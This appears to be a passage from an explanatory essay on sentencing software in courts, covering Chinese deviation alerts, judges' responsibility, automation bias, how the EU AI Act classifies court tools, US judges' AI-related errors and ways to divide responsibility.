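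The Supreme People's Court officially leaves judges free to disagree with AI. Its nationwide *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allow AI only to assist and let every user decide whether to use it. But the Opinions list deviation alerts under court management, separately from the tools that help judges decide cases, and allow AI results to inform supervision as well as judgments. The court president is also a user, so a judge's right to decline AI help offers little protection if the president can still receive the alert.

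Papagianneas and Junius argue that tighter control over judges may be one of the reform's goals, whereas many foreign scholars treat the loss of judicial autonomy as an unwanted side effect. In the official view, courts serve the aims of the Communist Party, and automation makes justice fairer partly because it helps the party-state to intervene when it wants to. This explains why the scholars' objections have had little effect on policy. It doesn't make them wrong, because a defendant with unusual circumstances can get an unsuitable sentence even if the system works as intended.

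A court could measure the pressure to conform by sending alerts only to the judge in a random half of cases, and to both the judge and a superior in the rest. If judges changed more sentences in the second group, the likely cause would be that a superior also received the alerts. The court could then ask independent experts whether the changes had improved the sentences. No Chinese court appears to have published such a comparison.

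### When past sentences become the standard

A model fitted to past sentences won't catch a mistake that most judges used to make, and it can also preserve the effects of a temporary crackdown. The Chinese government sometimes orders harsher action against certain crimes, as it did against organised crime in 2018, and judges then pass many unusually severe sentences. Shi points out that these can stay in the data after the campaign ends, so the software would treat a normal sentence as suspiciously light.

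The data also cover some places much better than others. In 2020, courts published about 83% of criminal judgments in Beijing but 40% in Tibet, so a national model might raise more false alarms in Tibet.

Judges who conform can then make the standard narrower. Suppose judges' first drafts always follow the pattern in the burglary example, and the program again flags drafts more than two standard deviations from the average. Every judge who gets an alert changes the sentence to the 24-month average to be safe. Once a year, the court refits the model to that year's final sentences.

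| Times refitted | Range with no alert | First drafts flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12 to 36 months | 5% |
| 1 | 13.7 to 34.3 months | 9% |
| 2 | 14.7 to 33.3 months | 12% |
| 3 | 15.5 to 32.5 months | 15% |

The range shrinks because the extreme sentences have disappeared from the data, so the next model predicts less variation. Under these assumptions it never stops shrinking, even though the crimes and the judges' own views stay the same. If judges moved each flagged sentence only as far as the nearest limit, the range would settle at about 12.6 to 35.4 months, so the result depends heavily on how cautious judges are. A court could prevent the problem by fitting the model to first drafts, or to sentences passed before the alerts began.

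One response is to compare drafts with selected good judgments instead of the whole archive. Xiao and colleagues (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, recommend that similar-case tools use the People's Court Case Database, which the SPC maintains, and include deviation alerts. This should remove many bad examples. But the database has only a few thousand cases for all areas of law, whereas the largest Chinese sentencing study described earlier used hundreds of thousands of criminal judgments. Many drafts would have no close match, and the SPC's choice of cases would matter even more.

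### Responsible for a narrower choice

Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told China's legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Supporters can argue that this protects defendants, because a judge who will answer for the result has a reason to resist a bad alert. But the judge may also fear superiors, and if the law leaves the decision to the judge while the court makes it risky to disagree with an alert, the judge is responsible for a choice that was only partly free.

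Chinese scholars disagree about how much software should help judges. Ji strongly supports software that saves judges time searching and helps them avoid omissions, but expects "endless trouble" if courts require judges to base decisions on it. Wang Yijue (2025) argues that an accurate prediction of a sentence need not be a just sentence. A model that perfectly predicts what most judges would do can still fail to account for a good reason to decide differently. Wang also worries that software meant to assist judges will end up controlling their decisions.

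Zheng Xi (2025) argues that the technology companies that build and maintain the systems also, in effect, take part in judging. For example, when engineers set the threshold for an alert, they help decide which sentences a judge must defend. Zheng wants rules that limit the companies' role.

### Pilots, general use and changes since 2022

Tools that suggest similar cases are in general use. By the end of 2021, 3,256 Chinese courts had them, according to figures Fan cites. This count doesn't show how many courts had deviation alerts, which need an extra step. The SPC called for software to monitor deviations in December 2018, but a month later Meng and Du wrote that some courts had "tried to develop" alerts to superiors, mainly for criminal sentencing.

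| System | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-case suggestions | General use by the end of 2021 | Help judges find comparable judgments |
| Deviation alerts to superiors | In some local systems; number of courts unknown | Supervise unusual decisions |
| Yibin platform | In local use by 2020 | Supervision and deadline warnings |
| Shanghai warning system | Used by the city's courts by 2021 | Supervise trials and enforcement |
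| Shanghai "206" system | Used by the city's courts | Assist throughout criminal cases |
| Jiangxi "judge e-assistant" | In provincial use by 2020 | Organise files and draft documents |
| Zhuhai district court's own AI model | In local use since September 2024 | Help judges handle cases |
| Shenzhen AI system | Pilot, now expanding to dozens more cities | Help judges handle more cases |
| Drafting of entire judgments | Experimental but growing | Write the facts, reasoning and verdict |

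Jiangxi's designers wanted to relieve overworked judges, not supervise them, but their system also records the decisions made at each step, which managers can inspect. The "206" system covers everything from pretrial detention to sentencing recommendations, according to *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), so prosecutors and judges may end up relying on the same software.

Human supervision has also become stronger since 2022. In 2023 the SPC began promoting a system in which court leaders review judgments, along with new indicators of judges' performance. The SPC's president says this differs from the old system of prior approval. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("How trial management works"), Fan warns that the new measures could still conflict with the principle that the judge who hears a case decides it and answers for it. Deviation alerts could become more powerful under this system, because leaders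 who already review judgments could use the alerts to find unusual ones.

*2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026) says the SPC is also connecting the courts through a single national platform that allows supervision of each case from start to finish. One platform could remove differences between local systems and make updates easier when the law changes. It could also spread a badly chosen threshold to every court at once.

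Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, find that Chinese law does not yet regulate judicial AI comprehensively. *China*, the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of AI in the country's justice system, reports that training in the tools is neither mandatory nor systematic. Judges may therefore have to answer to their superiors for departing from software they have not been trained to question.

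## Who is responsible when the software or the judge misses an error

Judges must accept a disclaimer before using the original version of SentencingACE. It makes each judge responsible for making sure a sentence is lawful, and the Sentencing Council accepts no liability for errors that judges make when using the tool. The Council promises only "reasonable endeavours" to keep the contents accurate and up to date. If the tool gives the wrong maximum sentence and a judge relies on it, the judge is still responsible for the unlawful sentence.

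A judge who misses an error rarely has to pay damages. In England and the United States, people generally can't sue judges over their decisions in court, and an honest mistake about the law is normally a matter for appeal rather than discipline. In practice, the judge is responsible in that the sentence counts as their own decision, which they have to justify and a higher court can overturn.

### Why the decision stays with the judge

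One reason is judicial independence. The people who maintain a table of maximum sentences have not heard the case, and nobody appointed them to decide it. If judges had to accept the software's output, anyone who could edit the table could change sentences. The European Union's AI Act rests on the same principle. One of the recitals, or explanatory notes, that introduce the law states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

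The other reason is that defendants need a decision they can appeal against. Walker could appeal against the seven-year sentence because a judge had passed it. The Court of Appeal only had to compare the sentence with the five-year maximum, and it made no difference whether the judge had opened SentencingACE or what the tool had displayed. If the law split responsibility for the sentence between the judge and the toolmaker, a prisoner might first have to prove which of them had caused the error.

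Laux and Ruschemeier add that nothing outside the legal process can establish whether a judicial decision is correct, so the only way to test one legal procedure is with another. Their argument is more convincing for some errors than for others. Anyone can see that seven is more than five, but only a court could settle whether the circumstances in Morgan's case were exceptional. A software company can't guarantee that a sentence is lawful if that depends on a judgment no court has made yet.

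So it makes sense for the Council to leave responsibility for each sentence with the judge. But the disclaimer leaves nobody clearly responsible for the consequences of a mistake in the tool, which can affect many cases. Suppose a tool lists the maximum for an offence as 36 months when it is 24. Courts pass 400 sentences a year for this offence, and in 6% of them the judge relies on the tool and imposes a term above the true maximum, which makes 24 unlawful sentences a year. If one of these offenders appeals, the appeal court will correct that sentence. Only the people who maintain the tool know that it showed every judge the wrong maximum, but the disclaimer doesn't require them to look for the other 23 sentences.

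### Responsible without the time to check

A person can be formally responsible for a decision without having much control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

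Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies can therefore make faulty software look safe. On this view, an institution should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

The court attorneys in Los Angeles could easily end up in a moral crumple zone. They have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds for each. Law students using the Default Assistant averaged 37 seconds per requirement. Experienced attorneys are probably faster, but if the court gave them the assistant, kept the four-minute pace and blamed them for every mistake they missed, it would hold them to a standard that its schedule made impossible to meet.

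A judge may also lack the information needed to check an alert. Looking up the maximum sentence for dangerous driving takes a minute. But if the software only labels a sentence "unusual", without listing the cases it used for comparison, the judge can't tell whether those cases were similar and can only trust the alert or ignore it.

Defenders of error checks can reply that judges had the same duty before the software existed. Walker's judge already had to know the five-year maximum, and a flag would only have given the judge one more chance to notice the mistake. It would be odd to blame software that gave a correct warning for the judge's error. This reply is strong for a tool like SentencingACE, because judges can choose whether to use it and can check its answers against an Act of Parliament.

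The case for holding the judge responsible is weaker if the court changes something else when it introduces the software. In Maryland, automating the sentencing worksheets may have removed the second check by commission staff. If so, more depended on the judge's review of each worksheet, even though the duty to review stayed the same on paper. Using a new tool to justify heavier caseloads has a similar effect.

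The reply also assumes that judges keep checking as carefully as before, which the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt. In the earlier example, the judge who relied entirely on the flags missed all 20 unflagged errors, but would probably have caught 19 of them working alone. So a court that encouraged judges to trust the system would share the blame for most of these errors, even though each judge had a duty to catch them.

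### What a record of the flags changes

Many programs record when a flag appeared and what the user did next. This log can greatly affect how people assess the judge, although it does not affect whether the sentence is lawful.

If software had flagged Walker's sentence and the judge had dismissed the warning after two seconds, the log would make it appear that the judge had ignored a clear and correct warning. A disciplinary body could reasonably take that more seriously than an oversight, which is how the error would look without the log.

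Hindsight can make such a dismissal look worse than it was. At the rough minimum base rate for Crown Court sentences, only about 11% of flags from the illustrative check would be correct. If a judge received 100 flags, about 89 would be false alarms, but an appeal would probably reveal only a correct flag that the judge had dismissed. To assess the judge fairly, an investigator would also have to look at the other 99. Even then, a high share of correct dismissals would be weak evidence that the judge had reviewed the flags carefully, since a judge who dismissed all 100 without reading them would be right about 89 times.

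If a judge follows a wrong flag, the log may protect them because it shows that the court's own software recommended the change, but it may also harm them as evidence that they never made an independent decision. If the software misread the date of an offence and the judge lengthened a lawful sentence as a result, the defence would want to see that log.

When the software flags a sentence as too long, a judge's mistake is more likely to be noticed if the judge ignores a correct flag than if the judge follows a false one. An offender left with an unlawfully long sentence has a strong reason to appeal, but one whose lawful sentence is shortened has no reason to complain, and the new sentence will probably look lawful to everyone else. A judge who wants to avoid criticism will therefore tend to follow flags that call for shorter sentences and ignore those that call for longer ones.

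Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that someone trying to prove in court that automation bias affected a decision will rarely succeed with that decision alone, because psychologists usually need many observations to establish a bias. Recreating the original conditions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They think the most practical evidence is an expert's review of the working conditions, including the instructions users received and the time stamps on their decisions.

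Time stamps are easy to misread, though. A judge who looked up the maximum sentence before writing the draft can safely dismiss a false flag in two seconds, and one who leaves a warning open during lunch will seem to have studied it for an hour. The evidence of inattention is much stronger if a judge dismisses 200 flags in a row in under three seconds each, including several about unfamiliar offences.

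A court that punishes judges based on these logs may also discourage them from using the software. SentencingACE is voluntary, and a judge who never opens it leaves no record of ignoring it. A judge who checked and misread the answer could therefore be worse off than one who didn't check.

### How the EU's AI Act treats court software

The AI Act regulates software according to the risk it poses. It allows "high-risk" systems but sets requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. This category includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case.

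Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to make the final decision, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. A disclaimer like the one for SentencingACE, which leaves every decision to the judge, would therefore not be enough to exempt an AI tool in the EU.

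Some of the simplest checks, which are also the easiest to inspect, probably fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A program that compares a sentence with a human-written table of maximums infers very little, so it is probably ordinary software. A mistake in the table could still affect hundreds of people.

The answer may change if a language model first reads the conviction date and the offence from the file. A tool that only extracts names and roles for clerks' summonses can be exempt. But the Commission treats linked components as a single system when their combined output materially influences a decision, so designers can't present the file reader and the legal check as separate tools and claim that each is harmless.

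#### The exception for deviations

A developer can claim an exemption for software meant to detect deviations from earlier decisions. The Act gives the example of a program that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A deviation alert for judges seems to fit this description, but the Commission's draft sets three limits.

First, the person must have finished their assessment before the software runs. Second, the software may compare the decision with earlier ones but may not work out criteria from them and propose a new decision. Third, someone must properly review any discrepancy before it affects the result. That review must cover both the alert and the evidence behind the original decision. The software must therefore give information about the discrepancy instead of only raising a flag.

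Under these limits, a program could show a judge that the sentence in a finished draft is 20 months above the average for similar cases, and list those cases. It would lose the exemption if it recommended a replacement sentence, as some Chinese platforms do.

The exemption also does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples of profiling, a company checks recruiters' decisions for deviations and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A system that rated individual judges by how often they deviated would probably lose the exemption for the same reason.

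It is harder to say whether a sentencing model profiles the offender. Such a model may predict a normal sentence from the offender's record, age and circumstances, which looks like evaluating a person. If courts treat this as profiling, the exemption will be of little use for sentencing. But the Commission accepts that software can compare officials' past eligibility decisions without profiling anyone, so it evidently doesn't regard every comparison of cases about people as profiling.

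#### Checks on a finished draft

Another exemption covers software that improves the result of work a person has already completed. In an example from the Commission's draft, an AI system compares a decision the judge has already written with the case file and lists factual questions that the decision doesn't seem to address. The system is exempt as long as it doesn't suggest how to answer them.

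It is less clear whether a language model that flags an unlawful sentence is exempt. The draft guidelines approve of software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work, which supports an exemption. But they also require that an improvement not change anyone's rights or legal position, and a correct flag on a seven-year sentence is meant to change the offender's legal position. To detect the error, the system may also have to apply the law to the facts, which is one of the tasks that make court software high-risk.

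The table gives the likely result for several designs. Only the second and last rows closely follow examples in the Commission's draft, and the others are interpretations.

| Software | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code with a table of maximums | Probably outside the Act | People wrote the rules |
| AI that lists factual questions missing from a finished draft | Exempt | It doesn't suggest answers |
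| Deviation alert on a finished draft | Exempt if someone reviews it properly and it profiles nobody | It only compares decisions |
| Deviation alert with a proposed sentence | High-risk | It suggests a new decision |
| AI that flags a draft sentence as unlawful | Unclear | It checks finished work but applies the law |
| AI that drafts the judgment | High-risk | It interprets the facts and the law |

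Deadline checks raise a similar problem. AI that sorts new claims by type can be exempt. If it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it is not exempt unless it makes only technical checks. Counting four years from an agreed date might be a technical check, but deciding whether DeAngelo had sent the two money orders that supposedly restarted the period would not be.

Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They should still document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*. Regulators can use the database to find exempt systems, but a defendant can't learn from it whether a judge used one in their case.

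#### Who has to deal with automation bias

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must help users stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

But the court, as deployer, controls the workload, which can also cause the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers such as courts plausibly have the same duty as providers for the causes they control, because the Act requires deployers to give overseers the support they need. A court that allowed only 20 seconds for a check could then be in breach even if the software company had supplied an excellent warning.

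They also fear that providers will treat the duty as just a requirement to display a notice. They think the measures have to work, because the Act requires effective oversight and a provider that fails could face a substantial fine. But strict enforcement might lead providers to design systems that encourage people to reject correct advice, since this would be good evidence that nobody was relying on the software too much. The extra mistakes would harm the court and the people whose cases it decides.

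A justice ministry that commissions its own software and puts it into service under its own name is the provider. If it also controls the courts' budgets and staffing, the software's designers and the courts' managers would both answer to it, so it would be harder for the designers to blame the workload and for the managers to blame the design.

#### When the rules apply

None of these duties for high-risk court systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending law on 24 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to another law firm, Cooley. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

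The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so the delay at least leaves time to include it.

The Commission's guidelines may also change. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will probably start from them when deciding whether a developer has classified a system correctly.

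### Two American judges and a New York bill

The best-known cases of judges answering for AI errors involve software that helped write decisions rather than check them. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew or replaced orders after lawyers found serious mistakes in them. *Two U.S. Judges Report AI-Induced Errors in Court Rulings* (Merken, 2025) describes how the judges explained themselves to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

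Judge Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without getting permission or telling anyone. The research went into a draft decision in a securities case, and Neals's chambers released the draft by mistake. Neals called the release "human error" and withdrew the draft as soon as someone pointed out the problem.

In Mississippi, a law clerk working for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order in a civil rights case. The order named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants and included allegations that were not in the complaint. Wingate replaced the order and at first declined to explain, citing "clerical errors". He later told Senator Chuck Grassley that posting the draft was "a lapse in human oversight".

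Neither draft had gone through the judge's usual review before release. The judges ran their own chambers and could decide how staff reviewed drafts, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. The errors were also easy to find by comparing the orders with the case papers. Both judges have since tightened their procedures, and Neals's chambers now has a written AI policy.

Wingate's use of AI might never have become public if Grassley had not asked. A judge can honestly call a wrong name a clerical error, but if the judge doesn't mention that an AI tool produced it, the court won't know to check whether the tool made similar mistakes in other cases. This matters more as judges' use of AI grows. In a Northwestern University survey released in March 2026, over 60% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily.

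Those figures come from the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the bill in November 2026 and plans to push for it in the 2027 session. It would let judges use AI but treat "fabricated legal authority" in a court order, such as a nonexistent statute or case, as misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction.

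A rule against invented law is fairly easy to enforce, because an investigator can look up the statute or case. But such a rule doesn't cover most of the errors that court checks are meant to catch. In Walker's case, the judge failed to apply a five-year maximum set by a real Act. A judge who misses an expired limitation period may cite no false authority. The bill, as the newspaper describes it, might not even cover the mistakes the paper reports in Wingate's order, which were invented facts and wrong names rather than invented law.

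This narrow scope is useful because judges might hide errors instead of correcting them if every legal mistake counted as misconduct. A disciplinary commission could also use such a broad rule to pressure judges whose decisions it disliked. Citing an invented case is different from an ordinary legal mistake because no reasonable disagreement about the law could lead a judge to do it.

New York's court system has also taken on some of the responsibility by letting its staff use only AI tools it has approved, and only after they complete a training course. A disciplinary body could therefore be more lenient with a judge who used an approved tool as instructed than with one who let an intern paste ChatGPT's answers into a draft. But the courts would then have to explain why they approved a tool that invented cases.

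### Dividing responsibility without weakening it

A court can keep the judge responsible for the sentence and still give other people their own duties. The most useful division gives each duty to whoever can most easily prevent the error.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily prevent it | What they should do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The rule table has the wrong maximum | Whoever maintains the table | Correct it and trace the affected sentences |
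| The file has the wrong conviction date | Court staff and the lawyers | Correct the record and rerun the check |
| The model takes the wrong date from the file | The software supplier | Fix the fault and report how often it occurs |
| The judge dismisses a correct flag | The judge | Correct the sentence |
| The court leaves too little time for checking | Court managers | Change the workload |

#### Named maintainers

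"Reasonable endeavours" is a vague promise because it doesn't specify who will update which rule, or by when. A court could instead name a person or office for each part of the rule table and require them to update it before a new law takes effect. They would also have to keep the table correct, warn users about gaps and trace past cases when they find a mistake, but they would not have to guarantee that every sentence was lawful.

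This would not threaten judicial independence as long as judges remained free to disagree with the table. Maintainers can't predict how courts will interpret a new law, as *Khan* showed, but it would be reasonable to require them to update the table within a few days of such a decision.

#### Published error logs

A published log would list known faults in the software and the dates when they affected cases. For example, lawyers could have learned from such a log that for nine days in 2020, the CPS case system calculated expiry dates for new Crown Court custody limits that were 56 days too early. In the example of the wrong maximum, a log might help the 23 offenders who had not appealed, because their lawyers would know which sentences to check.

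Publishing the log is riskier if it also shows how individual judges responded to flags. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's Australian consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals*, warns that software for monitoring judges may interfere with their independence. Litigants may also use data about judges to seek out a favourable one. France banned predictive analysis of individual judges in 2019, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. A court can avoid most of these risks by organising the public log by software rule and leaving out judges' names.

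Suppliers may dislike publishing their mistakes, and a long list could make a careful company seem worse than one that never checks for faults. A court could deal with this by using contracts that require every supplier to run the same tests on its software and publish the results.

#### Reasons for overriding a flag

If judges have to record why they dismissed a flag, an appeal court can see whether they had a good reason. When the flag concerns a legal limit, the reason may be only a few words, such as "offence committed after the maximum increased". The software's maintainers could also use these notes to find rules that cause many false alarms.

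The drawback is that agreeing with the software takes less work than disagreeing. In the earlier example, 490 of the 670 flags were wrong, and explaining why would take about eight hours at a minute per note. If judges also had to explain why they accepted a flag, as Shi proposes for China, the total would be about 11 hours. Removing the incentive to agree seems worth the extra three hours.

This duty suits flags about legal limits better than deviation alerts. A judge can say in one line why a maximum doesn't apply, but explaining why a lawful sentence is longer than average could take a page. That extra work would create the same pressure to conform as in Chinese courts. The software could also undermine the duty by offering a menu with "not applicable" at the top, which a busy judge could select every time.

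#### Correction without an appeal

When the error is clear, correcting it quickly usually matters more than finding who was to blame. The slip rule gives Crown Court judges 56 days to correct a sentence. A court could run its check on every sentence within the first week and again shortly before the 56 days end, after the maintainers have updated the table. If either check had flagged Walker's sentence, the judge could have corrected it by July 2024, but Walker waited until February 2026 for the Court of Appeal to do so.

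Kansas courts can correct an illegal sentence at any time while the offender is serving it. The longer period suits errors like Singh's, which nobody raised until long after the English limit had passed. Kansas also defines an illegal sentence narrowly, which helps stop the procedure from becoming a second appeal about whether a lawful sentence was too harsh.

Late corrections are harder to justify when they make a sentence longer. An offender may have spent months planning for a release date, and would need a hearing and probably a lawyer before a judge changed it. One compromise would be to allow reductions at any time but increases only within a short period. This would leave some sentences unlawfully short, as already happens when the Court of Appeal finds an error in the offender's favour but can't impose a harsher sentence.

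Correcting an unlawful sentence can't give back time already spent in prison. If the software and the judge both miss the error, the prisoner may get no compensation, because a disclaimer protects the toolmaker and immunity protects the judge. The state could compensate anyone kept in prison too long by an unlawful sentence, without making them prove whether the software or the judge was at fault. Because the state chooses the software and sets the judges' workload, having to pay would also give it a financial reason to improve both.
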